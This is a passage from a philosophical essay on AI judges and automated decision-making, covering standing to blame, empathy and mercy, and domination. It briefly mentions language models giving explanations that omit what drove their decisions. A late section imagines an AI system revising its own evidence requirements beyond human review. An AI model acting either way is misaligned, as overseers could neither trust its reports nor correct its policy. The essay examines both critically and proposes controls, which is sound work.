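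R. Jay Wallace thinks hypocritical blame violates equality. Everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval. According to Wallace, anyone who blames someone else also commits to examining their own conduct. A liar who blames you for lying, and never examines his own conduct, ignores your interest while protecting his own.

Todd argues that hypocrisy and involvement matter because both are evidence that the critic isn't committed to the values the act violates. Being committed means endorsing those values and being at least somewhat motivated to act on them. Todd imagines a death-camp commander who secretly opposes the Nazis and must send someone to watch the fence. The commander picks the guard he thinks most likely to let prisoners escape, but the guard raises the alarm and the prisoners die. Todd thinks the commander can still condemn the guard, even though he gave the order.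 He also thinks a clean record isn't enough to show commitment. In another of his cases, a shopkeeper has never stolen anything, but only because he has no car to reach other shops, and his outrage at a shoplifter is as hollow as a thief's would be.

### Daniel's judge

The AI judge has no special difficulty with warrant. If it is as accurate as a human judge, its grounds for believing that Daniel is guilty are presumably as good.

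The machine also seems less open to the charge of hypocrisy. A human judge who took drugs at university may now punish people for possessing them, but the machine has never burgled a house or wanted to. It also doesn't protect its own reputation while attacking Daniel's, which is what troubles Wallace about hypocrisy. It might still face a related charge, because language models sometimes give explanations that leave out what tipped their decisions. A fraudster could fairly resent being blamed for dishonesty by a model that does this.

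A more practical worry is that the model may have been involved in the wrongdoing. If Daniel had committed fraud, he might have used the same language model to write the false invoices. He could then answer its blame with one of the retorts on Cohen's list, "You helped me to do it." On Todd's view, the help would count against the model only if it showed a lack of commitment to honesty, and if Daniel had tricked the model, its help would do little to show that.

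But on Todd's account, an AI judge needs some commitment to the values it applies. A clean record doesn't show that commitment, because an object with no values also has a clean record. It is unclear whether training a system to act consistently on a value makes the system endorse it.

The business condition is the hardest to apply. Sentencing Daniel is a judge's business, and not a passer-by's, because the judge holds an office. If holding the office is enough, a legislature could give the office to a machine. But the judge may also need to belong to the community in whose name she condemns him.

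### The community that condemns

Antony Duff's *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005) treats responsibility as a relation between a person, what she did, and those to whom she must answer. A lecturer answers to his colleagues for his teaching but not for his religion. In a liberal democracy, people answer to their fellow citizens for their crimes, and the court claims to speak in the citizens' name. Duff thinks American case titles that begin "People v." fit this idea better than the English "Regina v.", which suggests subjects answering to a sovereign.

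In *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, Duff describes a conviction as formal censure, which the offender should come to accept as a judgment on what he did. A trial respects him by treating him as someone who can answer for his actions, either as a member of the community or, if he is visiting from abroad, as its guest. On this view, an offender answers to people who share a civic life with him, and an AI judge doesn't obviously share in that life.

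Duff's account of defendants makes the difficulty worse. He thinks a person can properly stand trial only if she can respond to moral reasons as well as threats. To grasp something as a reason, she must be able to see it as something she could care about, which takes emotion as well as intellect. Threats might deter someone who lacks this capacity, but she could not take part in a trial. Duff sets this requirement only for the accused, but it would be odd to demand less moral understanding from the judge who condemns her.

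In *Moral Zombies*, Barrow (2022) summarises Carissa Véliz's argument that algorithms can't be answerable to people because a being that has never felt pleasure or pain can't value anything or recognise other people's moral claims. Barrow objects that nobody can check from outside whether a system is sentient, which makes sentience an awkward test for legal liability.

Altehenger and Menges argue in *The point of blaming AI systems* that people have some reason to blame AI systems, because blame has useful effects, such as changing how its target behaves in future. They accept that blame probably can't serve as retribution, since present systems plausibly have no conscious experiences and wouldn't be hurt by it. They also distinguish whether blaming a system makes sense from whether the system is blameworthy. So even if they are right, an AI judge could be a useful target of criticism without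 being anyone's fellow citizen.

Whether a machine can blame people depends on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cognitive theories, on which blaming someone means judging that there is a mark against her moral record. A system that can work out that someone did wrong and had no excuse comes close to blaming in this sense. For Todd, blame also involves an attitude such as indignation, which a system without feelings would lack. But lacking indignation can't disqualify a machine from being a judge, because nobody thinks a conviction is invalid if the human judge felt none.

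### Judges who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson 2019) gives a more concrete account of why the judge should belong to the community. It defends role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could also be judged under the same rules. A juror who convicts someone could one day be on trial herself. She can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and her verdict is part of a system in which citizens rule themselves. An AI judge will never go through a trial or serve a sentence. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can be defendants too.

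Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that this argument gives a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines produce better results by every measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, which raises separate questions about empathy.

Human judges, however, rarely face the fates they impose. A judge with a good salary and a house is unlikely ever to stand trial for stealing food. Sometimes the roles can't be reversed. A judge in a juvenile court will never be 15 again, and a citizen who rules on asylum claims will not have to seek asylum in her own country.

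A defender can answer that role-reversibility requires only that the law could apply to the judge, however unlikely that is. If a judge drives drunk, another judge can convict her. This answers the objection about the well-paid judge but not the one about the asylum judge. It also makes the requirement rather formal, since a bare legal possibility may not make a comfortable judge imagine herself in Daniel's place. If role-reversibility is supposed to affect how people judge, many professional judges will fall short. Juries do better because their members come from the population they judge, so the argument defends juries better than it defends human judges in general. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat the criminal jury as their central case.

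Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. Role-reversibility may therefore be necessary only while judges are human. One such end could be to stop people from imposing harsh penalties that they will never suffer. A country with AI judges could pursue this by having randomly chosen citizens set the sentencing rules, and by using the same system to sentence government ministers and everyone else. A substitute is harder to find if the purpose of role-reversibility is for citizens to deliver the verdict themselves.

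### Bearing the weight of a sentence

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) argues that someone facing life in prison deserves a judge who appreciates what the sentence means for his particular life, endorses it as her own decision, and feels the seriousness of imposing it. Without such a judge, the defendant is denied "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. This holds even if human experts would agree with a machine's sentence. A court that used the same fair machine for everyone would treat all defendants alike, but no judge would recognise any of them as a vulnerable fellow human being.

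Susienka accepts that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility for a decision. Even if they could, in her view, they would lack the relationships from which a judge's or doctor's duties arise. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose practice in taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to an actual person may start to ask whether the law is right. This benefit depends on how often judges ask that question and whether anyone listens to them.

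Human judges can fail Susienka's test too. A judge who hurries through 40 guilty pleas in a morning can hardly take in what each sentence will mean. The argument therefore supports giving judges enough time as much as it supports requiring them to be human, and a court whose human judges lacked that time would not meet the test.

It is also hard to say what Daniel gains from a judge who lies awake thinking about him, since he may never know. One answer is that people care how others regard them even when they can't find out. A woman whose friends secretly despise her has lost something, even if her life seems unchanged to her. A judge who takes his case to heart is therefore plausibly worth something to Daniel, but this doesn't show that he should accept a greater risk of wrongful conviction to get one. Susienka allows that a society might sometimes reasonably choose the machine. She also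 doesn't want to deny AI judges to people who prefer them, for instance because human courts have a history of treating those people unfairly. The right to a human decision that she proposes therefore looks like one that a defendant could give up.

Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, are more concerned with what happens to judges. They distinguish the intrinsic worth of every human being, which no technology can reduce, from the social dignity that comes with a role. Judges have social dignity largely because they give reasons and keep bad evidence and arguments from deciding cases. If they become overseers of a machine's output, they could lose that dignity, and the courts could lose public trust. Tamez and Symons want AI systems to work like clerks, who find precedents and draft memos but leave the decision to the judge. They doubt a system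 could replace a respected colleague whose disagreement makes a judge think again.

Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer outcomes and fewer people in prison would justify a loss of status for judges. They reply partly that the benefits of algorithmic tools are still too small, and partly that human involvement also protects the dignity of defendants. The first reply gets weaker as the tools improve, and the second needs support from an argument like Susienka's. Courts don't exist for the sake of judges, and Tamez and Symons themselves say it might be good for some roles to lose dignity. Their strongest remaining point is about public trust, but that concerns perceived legitimacy.

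### If the standing belongs to the state

A simple reply to much of this is that the judge never needed standing of her own. Suppose the judge who sentences Daniel burgled houses when she was young. People might want her to resign if they found out, but few would think her past alone cancelled his conviction. She was speaking for the public, which doesn't share her hypocrisy. If a human judge's lack of standing doesn't matter, a machine's may not either, and the legislature could authorise the machine to speak for the public instead.

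On this view, the state's hypocrisy and complicity matter, not the judge's. Lacey and Pickard (2020) describe the argument that a state which fails to correct serious injustice, such as a lack of schooling and jobs, shares responsibility for the crimes that result and may lose its right to censure the people who commit them. They think the argument is mistaken despite its intuitive appeal. Christopher Bennett argues that a criminal law designed to censure people claims an authority of "moral oversight" over them, and that the state's legitimacy then depends on whether it can justify that claim. Replacing the judge with a machine doesn't help or hurt the state on either count. If the state's neglect makes it complicit in Daniel's burglary, it remains complicit whether a human or a machine delivers the verdict.

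Courts distinguish a fine from a tax and often tell offenders why what they did was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger view that criminal law exists to regulate harmful conduct and that blame is incidental to it. If that view were right, nobody in the courtroom would need standing to blame, and Daniel could object to the machine only on other grounds.

The case of the burglar judge shows that a state can condemn people through someone who has no right to condemn them herself, but not that it can do so through something that can't condemn at all.

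### Condemnation without a condemner

An object can express condemnation without feeling it. If a tennis club's committee decides that a member cheated and sends him a letter of censure, the letter expresses the committee's view. Daniel's case is different because no human has formed a view of what he did. The legislature has condemned burglary in general, but Duff thinks a community that takes crimes seriously must also respond to each one after it happens.

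The club's members could try to close this gap by agreeing that anyone the line cameras catch cheating is thereby censured, and that the machine will send the notice. A cheat who received it would understand what his fellow members thought of his conduct. Courts already rely on conventions like this. A judge who privately thinks a drug law is foolish still condemns a dealer when she pronounces him guilty. Duff similarly allows that an offender's public apology can count as a ritual even if the offender doesn't mean it. Perhaps condemnation likewise doesn't require a mind that condemns.

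However, Duff also insists that the offender has to apologise himself. The state can take money from his bank account, but it can't apologise for him. Condemnation may likewise be something the citizens have to do themselves. They do something when they adopt a rule in advance, but much less than when one of them hears what Daniel did and tells him, on behalf of the rest, that it was wrong.

Duff distinguishes expression, which can go in one direction only, from communication, which seeks a response. He thinks punishment can be justified, if at all, as an attempt to persuade the offender to recognise the wrong and make amends. A fixed-rule system can't hold that conversation, but a language model could answer Daniel's excuses patiently and change its finding if one turned out to be good. Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that challenging a critic's standing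 is useful because it starts a dialogue that can bring the two sides' moral understanding closer. Daniel might learn more from an hour of such dialogue with a machine than from five minutes with a tired judge. But he owes his apology to his neighbour and his fellow citizens, and a machine can't accept it for them unless they have some way of hearing it.

If this is right, the court needs a person who can speak for the citizens. She must learn what Daniel did, agree that he deserves condemnation and listen to his answer. She could be a judge or a juror. She doesn't have to calculate how long the sentence should be, and she can rely on a machine's analysis of the evidence as juries now rely on DNA tests. But she can't sincerely condemn a man she believes to be innocent, so she must be free to refuse. If the AI system is more accurate than she is, some of her refusals will let guilty people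 go.

### Decisions that blame nobody

Very little of this applies to the invented benefits agency. A woman who can walk 60 metres has done nothing wrong, so the agency doesn't need standing to blame her in order to refuse her claim. Most tax assessments and asylum rulings don't require that standing either. A defendant at a bail hearing is still presumed innocent, and a parole board estimates the risk posed by a prisoner whom a court has already condemned. Susienka's argument does cover some of these decisions, but it relies on recognition rather than a right to condemn. She applies it, for example, to patients who are refused cover for life-saving treatment.

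The public may not see condemnation as a special case, since the 2022 court experiments gave no clear sign that people object more to an AI judge when the decision condemns someone.

But agencies do sometimes accuse people. Indiana's notices about "failure to cooperate" came close to blaming claimants for a missing signature, and an agency that finds benefit fraud is accusing someone of lying. Suppose 200 of the agency's 10,000 appeals depend on whether the claimant was dishonest. The argument from standing gives the agency a reason to have a person decide those 200, but not to keep its officers on the other 9,800.

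## Whether fair judgment requires empathy

The argument from standing applies only when a decision blames someone. A broader worry is that machine judges feel nothing for the people whose cases they decide. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, raised it in a June 2026 newspaper article, which Scottish Legal News summarised in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He thinks a judge must be able to empathise with people, including with "their failings and their follies", and that AI can't.

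Psychologists use "empathy" for at least three capacities: perspective-taking (working out what someone thinks or feels), shared feeling (feeling something like it yourself) and concern (wanting things to go well for them). *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) calls these cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy. People can have one without the others. A good con artist is skilled at perspective-taking but has no concern for his victims, and a surgeon can care about a patient without sharing her pain.

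A judge might need empathy to understand the facts, to show people that she has recognised them, or to know when mercy is due. A machine without experience could serve one of these purposes but not another.

### Understanding the facts

Suppose an asylum seeker smiles while she describes a beating. One official decides she is lying. Another realises that people sometimes smile when they are ashamed, and asks her another question. Perspective-taking is necessary here, because nobody can judge whether her story is true without some idea of how a person in her position would tell it.

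A system with no experience of its own could plausibly work out what a person means. Language models learn from many first-person accounts, and an asylum agency could test one on old interviews where later evidence showed what the applicant had meant. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that automated decisions favour facts that are easy to quantify, and that databases record what people did without their reasons. This objection applies well to simpler systems, such as a risk score built from a dozen variables, but less well to a language model, which can read the reasons in the applicant's own statement.

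Solove and Matsumi also defend the role of feeling in judgment. They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable or important, and write that algorithms "do not think, and they do not feel." A judge who has lived with a bad back may see at once why a claimant's pain after walking 30 metres matters. But judges have never had most of the experiences they rule on, and a judge who relies on her own feelings may misread someone who reacts differently. If a machine understands people as accurately as she does, her feelings haven't brought her closer to the truth than the machine.

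Concern can improve accuracy too, because an official who cares is more likely to read the last page of the file or telephone the doctor. A machine can read every page without caring. It may be worse at noticing that a document is missing and asking for it, but the agency can measure how often it does so. These arguments all treat empathy as a way of getting the facts right, so none of them applies when the human and the machine are equally accurate.

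### Recognising the person

Besides a correct ruling, a claimant may want whoever decided her case to have seen her as a person, which is close to what Susienka thinks a judge owes a defendant who faces life in prison. A machine can do part of this by taking her perspective. For example, if she wrote that she can't manage the stairs in her building, its decision letter can address the stairs. But a system without experience can only write as if it shared her feelings or cared about her.

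*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies to personal stories with replies by people, in four experiments with 556 participants. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Canadian crisis line. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate by 0.83 points on a five-point scale when they didn't know who had written each reply, and by 0.38 points when they did.

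Those raters were onlookers, and people who receive a reply may see it differently. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between truthfully labelled human and AI responders. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said they felt more heard by them. When the replies concerned events in participants' own lives, the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the AI only on stories for which they had chosen it, which may have raised its ratings. Compared with good human replies, the AI's replies did not reliably feel more authentic or make people feel more connected to the responder.

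Telling people that an AI wrote a piece of advice seems to reduce their belief in shared feeling more than their belief in perspective-taking or concern. In two experiments, Festor and colleagues asked 1,141 people to rate relationship advice for all three. AI-written advice scored higher than human-written advice for perspective-taking and concern, and about the same for shared feeling. In the second experiment, where the labels were more prominent, advice labelled as AI-written scored 3.08 out of 5 for shared feeling and advice labelled as human-written scored 3.41, regardless of who wrote it. The AI label also lowered ratings of overall quality, but it had no significant effect on ratings of perspective-taking or concern.

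Most of the chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) thought that human empathy differs from a chatbot's in both "resonating" and "caring". So people may rate a text highly for seeming to care but doubt, on reflection, that whatever wrote it cared.

Involving a person doesn't necessarily make AI advice seem more empathic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated medical advice as less empathic when they believed it came from an AI, and their ratings were just as low when they believed a doctor and an AI had produced it together. By contrast, even minimal human review closed the fairness gap in the court experiments. Human involvement might therefore convince people that a procedure is fair without making them feel that anyone cared about them.

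All these ratings are evidence about recognition, because feeling heard is part of what people want from it, but they provide very little evidence about understanding. The raters judged how a reply seemed to them, and nobody checked whether its writer had understood the facts. A refusal letter could describe a claimant's pain movingly and still be wrong about how far she can walk.

High ratings don't guarantee recognition either. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave three language models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and human writers 3.71, although the models' replies tended to follow a template. If every claimant gets the same warm formula, the warmth doesn't show that the system responded to anything specific about her. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* adds that a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it. Conversely,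 it seems a claimant could feel recognised when nobody has recognised her. The replies in these studies also offered comfort or advice, and a sentence that sounds kind from a friend, such as "This must be so hard for you", could be insulting in a letter that stops someone's income.

### When mercy is due

Some people who plead for mercy are asking the judge to assess accurately what they deserve. If Daniel, the burglar, broke into his neighbour's house to escape a snowstorm, he may deserve less than the usual sentence, and a judge who gives him less is applying the law well. Mercy in the stricter sense means giving someone less punishment than he deserves, as when Daniel deserves two years but the judge gives him one because his mother is dying.

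Solove and Matsumi note that lawyers have argued since antiquity about whether to apply rules rigidly or make exceptions out of compassion. They think good decisions about people combine some consistency with "some swerves for special cases", and that machines are bad at making these exceptions.

To know when to make an exception, a judge must first work out what prison would mean for Daniel and his mother, which a machine could also do. It is less clear that anyone has to share their grief to see that it matters. If a dying mother is a good reason for a shorter sentence, it is a reason for other offenders in Daniel's position too, and a legislature could write it into the rules. A defender of human judges can reply that no list of reasons is ever complete, and that compassion helps a judge notice the missing ones. A language model isn't limited to a list either, but a court couldn't assume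 that it would be sensitive to such reasons, since sympathy had no effect on GPT-4o's rulings in Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment.

Concern is harder to replace. Mercy is an act one person does for another's sake, and a machine that cares about nobody can shorten Daniel's sentence, but not for his sake. Daniel gets home to his mother either way, so he loses only the meaning of the act. If that meaning matters, the court could let a machine set the sentence and allow a human panel to reduce it but never increase it.

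The panel would not make anyone serve longer, but it could still be unfair. Suppose it considers 1,000 equally deserving offenders, half of whom share its members' background, and shortens 100 sentences. If 80 of those go to offenders who share that background, they are four times as likely to receive mercy as the others.

### Empathy for people like oneself

Festor and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who describes human empathy as limited, biased and selective. People feel it more readily for those they love than for strangers, and nearly everyone who comes before a court is a stranger to the judge.

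In the Louisiana study of juvenile sentences after football defeats, the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that the extra punishment fell mainly on Black defendants. The study concerns disappointment rather than empathy, but it suggests that a judge's emotions don't affect all defendants equally. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that female immigration judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants' cases are very unlikely to explain such a large gap within one court. But the figures don't isolate the effect of empathy, because the stricter judge may have been more suspicious, and they don't show which judge was right.

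The most direct evidence is still the war-crimes experiment, in which sympathy swayed the federal judges. The researchers varied the sympathy themselves, so differences between real cases can't explain the effect. However, the judges may not have been wrong to be influenced by sympathy.

*Law, trust and human judgement at the heart of justice*, a Victoria Law Foundation report, describes a talk in which the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria stressed objectivity. The report compares law to medicine in requiring "empathy without partiality". This is easier with some kinds of empathy than with others. A judge can deliberately try to take each party's point of view and can be concerned for all of them. Sharing each party's feelings equally is harder, because shared feeling tends to come unprompted and more easily for people like oneself.

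A machine with no feelings avoids that problem, but it might learn the same favouritism from human writing. Festor and colleagues expect the divisive side of human empathy to appear in empathic AI too. An asylum agency could test for this favouritism by giving the system the same story many times with different names and nationalities.

Partiality counts against human judges only if it makes their decisions worse than a machine's. If human and machine judges make the same errors in the same cases, this argument fails, and so do the arguments about understanding.

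### Law without experience behind it

In an August 2026 lecture, Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, said he feared that AI could one day produce outcomes that are fairer and more predictable than those of human judges, and just as learned (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*). He asked whether handing judgment to machines would make law unrecognisable by separating it from "the qualia and the intersubjectivity that created and sustained it". Qualia are the felt qualities of conscious experience, such as how pain feels. Intersubjectivity is, roughly, people's shared awareness of one another's experience.

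His worry concerns the legal system as a whole, so it could be justified even if no individual defendant had a complaint. Courts compensate people for pain because the people who made the law knew what pain was like. If machines developed that law for 50 years by building on one another's rulings, it might drift away from what matters to people, and no judge would feel that anything was wrong. But such drift would produce bad decisions, and Quinlan is imagining fairer ones. People living under the decisions would also still have experiences, and could complain and vote. The worry is therefore a better reason to keep humans in legislatures and the highest courts, which develop the law, than to have them decide 10,000 disability appeals.

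Quinlan may instead mean that law should come from beings that have experiences, even if the results are no better. To illustrate what AI writing lacks, he had an AI turn his favourite poem into lyrics in the style of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. A listener might reasonably care whether anybody meant the words of a song, however good it sounds, but it is less obvious that a claimant should accept a greater risk of losing her income so that a conscious being can write the letter about her claim.

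### Contested values

Eric Alston and William Lehr defend human judgment on different grounds, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They identify three kinds of hard case. A novel case has facts that the law was not designed to cover. In an imprecise case, the facts are settled but the legal standard doesn't determine whether they meet it. An incommensurable case requires the judge to weigh interests that have no common measure.

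A test of whether someone "can walk 50 metres" could produce three kinds of hard case. One claimant can walk 200 metres, but only in a powered exoskeleton. Another can walk 60 metres, but is in pain after 30. A third could pass if she took a drug that dulls her mind, so the judge has to weigh her clarity of thought against public money.

Alston and Lehr argue that a machine can decide a case only if somebody has already settled the relevant values, but the purpose of a hard case is to settle them. Using a machine passes that political choice to the people who design and govern the system. They don't expect more capable AI to change this, though they would use AI in routine matters and to limit bias. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen raise a related objection in a paper summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). They say that a court that asks a language model for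 the ordinary meaning of a law replaces the judge's own ruling with a prediction of many people's subjective judgments.

This is doubtful as a claim about what machines can do. A language model could give an answer about exoskeletons that none of its designers had considered, and a human judge also brings values that she formed long before the case. The difference is that a judge's office entitles her to settle such questions, while the model's answer would depend on whatever values it happened to acquire in training. Alston and Lehr themselves conclude that choosing judges is inherently political.

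Their argument is therefore about who may settle contested values, and has little to do with empathy. A properly appointed judge could rule on the exoskeleton without empathy, but a machine would still need someone to authorize it, even if it somehow shared every claimant's pain.

The argument also doesn't require a human in every case that raises a contested question. If 40 claimants a year have exoskeletons, a tribunal can decide once whether walking in one counts, and the AI system can apply that ruling to the other 39. It is harder to apply one ruling to everyone in the case of the claimant with the drug, because the right balance may depend on what her work and family demand of her, and those demands will be different for the next claimant.

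## Whether being ruled by algorithms offends equality or freedom

An officer who decides disability appeals can take away a claimant's income, and she has no comparable power over him. Many people find that imbalance troubling even when the officer is kind and decides correctly. Two leading accounts of what is wrong with such power suggest that being ruled by machines could be better, even though a machine would have the same power over her payments. This is because both accounts are mainly about the power of other people.

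### Inferiority and domination

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that many familiar political ideas rest on a claim against inferiority, a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases of such inferiority. One person can stand below another in power, authority, or the regard others show her. Government raises the problem because nobody can escape its power and because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

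People can be put in an inferior position without being worse off in other ways. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny imagines a law with harsher penalties for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, even though both penalties deter equally well. Black people are just as safe as white people, but the law still ranks them lower.

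Some differences in power are harmless, such as those that are brief or easy to avoid. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp 2023), a review of Kolodny's book, lists conditions that can make even the state's power acceptable. Impersonal reasons must justify the hierarchy, officials must have no more discretion than those reasons justify, and everyone must have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power. Sharp also objects that Kolodny never explains which human interest the claim against inferiority protects.

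Philip Pettit starts from the republican idea of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome. On this view, a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere in her important choices at will, even if nobody does. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak, so that she speaks only with his permission. Nora's husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* dominates her as long as the law gives him power over her, even if he means well. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

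The two accounts differ about who can commit the wrong. Pettit thinks any agent, including a company or a state, can dominate people, but he agrees with Kolodny that a human being can be inferior only to another human being.

If only people can be social superiors, a claimant can't be a machine's inferior, even when its decision goes against her. And if the machine has no will, she doesn't depend on anybody's will when it decides her case. Müller (2023) asks in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* whether algorithms could therefore make the old problem of political authority disappear.

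### Rules that apply themselves

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that people who object to domination or hierarchy should largely welcome automation. Both groups rely on the rule of law, which makes officials follow public rules instead of their own wishes. But someone has to interpret the rules. For example, US police may search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if voters approved that standard and courts hear complaints about it, an officer still has wide latitude over whom to search.

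Pettit accepts official discretion only if people can contest decisions, punish abuses, and have good grounds to trust the officials. They must also have equal influence over the laws, which must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Someone who loses can then put it down to "tough luck" rather than hostility. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a person whom the police search against her will is still at an officer's mercy, and that trust in officials is hard to secure. They think people might have to put up with human discretion if it were unavoidable, but that automation now offers an alternative.

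Sparks and Jayaram point out that an automated system has no moods and that nobody gains by flattering it. It applies the same test every day, so people can plan around the test if the agency publishes it. Kolodny himself has seen an advantage in inherited laws, because dead lawmakers can't be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think machines offer the same advantage in applying the law.

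This argument works best for fixed-rule systems, but a fixed rule can't capture a standard like "reasonable suspicion." An agency would need a statistical predictor or a language model to apply it, and by choosing the model, the agency would choose how to fill the gap in the law, as with the contract advice in the Vanderbilt study. Replacing many officers with one model makes decisions more consistent, but it doesn't make the published law clearer to the people who must obey it.

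### Power in fewer hands

Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that automation is only a tool of human power, since people write the system, buy it, adjust it and decide when to switch it off. They reply that even a self-interested ruler does less harm by setting general criteria in advance than by deciding each case as he pleases, because his subjects at least know what to expect. But they think automation properly reduces domination only if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the system, those affected can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm that encodes the bankers' own interests would not meet these conditions.

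Müller thinks automation does not resolve the basic complaint. Algorithmic rules may limit how people use their power, but those who deploy the algorithms still have power over everyone else.

Suppose the invented benefits agency has 40 officers, who each decide 250 of its 10,000 appeals a year. An officer who dislikes young claimants can harm at most 250 people a year. If an automated system replaces the officers, one engineer may set how much medical evidence claimants need to show they are in pain. She could stop hundreds of people's payments by raising that threshold slightly, without any change in the law.

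Pettit distinguishes a state's power to single out individuals from its power to choose what rules to impose on everyone. Automation can greatly reduce the first power while concentrating the second. An officer can pick on a claimant whose manner annoys him. An engineer with no access to individual files can't easily do that, but she can change the policy for everyone.

The claimant may also know the officer's name, but she has probably never heard of the engineer. Naudts (2024) observes in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* that people usually deal with data-driven systems on terms set by others, over which they have little control. Kolodny's reply to his critics covers this sort of influence. He holds that people with more opportunity to shape the frameworks that govern everyone's lives have greater power over others.

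On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a person becomes someone's inferior only if the difference in power affects how the two think or act towards each other. A powerful engineer whom nobody has heard of might therefore make no one her inferior. She could still dominate people, because they can be dominated without knowing it, but she must know that she has the power. If she has accidentally made the system harsher on claimants with poor grammar, she doesn't dominate them through that fault while she is unaware of it. Once she finds the fault and can choose whether to correct it, they depend on her will.

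*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's view that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty. Automating a decision removes the doorkeeper, but the person who controls the automated system can still close the door.

The agency can check that person's power by publishing every change to the system, requiring an independent body to approve changes before they take effect, and keeping engineers away from individual files. Its contract can forbid the supplier to alter or withdraw the system on its own. These controls may be easier to enforce than rules for 40 officers, because there are fewer people to watch and software can record every change. But if the controls fail, a dishonest engineer can harm 10,000 claimants, 40 times as many as a dishonest officer. Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy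 notes, so whether automation reduces it depends on how well the agency controls the few people who still have power over the system.

### A machine that changes its own policy

Sparks and Jayaram also assume that the machine isn't an agent with a will. They set aside very advanced AI that has something like one, which they considered a remote possibility when they wrote. That possibility is harder to set aside now that AI systems can work out their own steps towards a goal.

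Pettit defines an agent as something that reliably brings about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, though Pettit doesn't discuss AI. Some agents, such as a team of lifeguards with a drill for each emergency, only follow ready-made plans. Others make new plans as circumstances change, as a local council does when it looks for ways to keep the public safe.

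A fixed-rule benefits system is at most like the lifeguards. Suppose instead that the agency tells an AI system to reduce wrongful payments and lets it revise its own evidence requirements. The system detects that claims based on back pain are often wrong and starts requiring a specialist's letter, which many poor claimants can't get. No legislator, official or engineer chose that policy. If nobody can review or reverse it, the claimants are exposed to a power that nobody controls, and the system looks rather like Pettit's planning agent.

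Whether this counts as domination depends partly on whether the machine can know that it has power over people. It could represent that fact and use it in planning, but someone who thinks knowledge requires consciousness may deny that this counts as knowing. On Kolodny's account, the machine still makes nobody inferior, since it isn't a human being. But the claimants still can't get the specialist's letter or change the requirement, and it is little comfort to them that nobody ranks above them. Their predicament is a reason to doubt that inferiority is the only thing wrong with unchecked power.

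The agency can prevent this without a human decision in every case by letting the system propose new evidence requirements but not adopt them. Officials would then need to understand the proposals well enough to refuse them, and to check that the system hadn't changed its practice without changing its written policy. A machine that never rewrites its rules also needs limits, because even Pettit's lifeguards could dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

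### Nobody to resent

Sparks and Jayaram favour automation, but they expect most people to feel uneasy about being sent to prison by a machine, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They doubt that role-reversibility fully explains this unease, because the mere possibility of changing places seems too weak. If a country chose a few children at random to rule for life, anyone might have been chosen, but the result would hardly be democratic.

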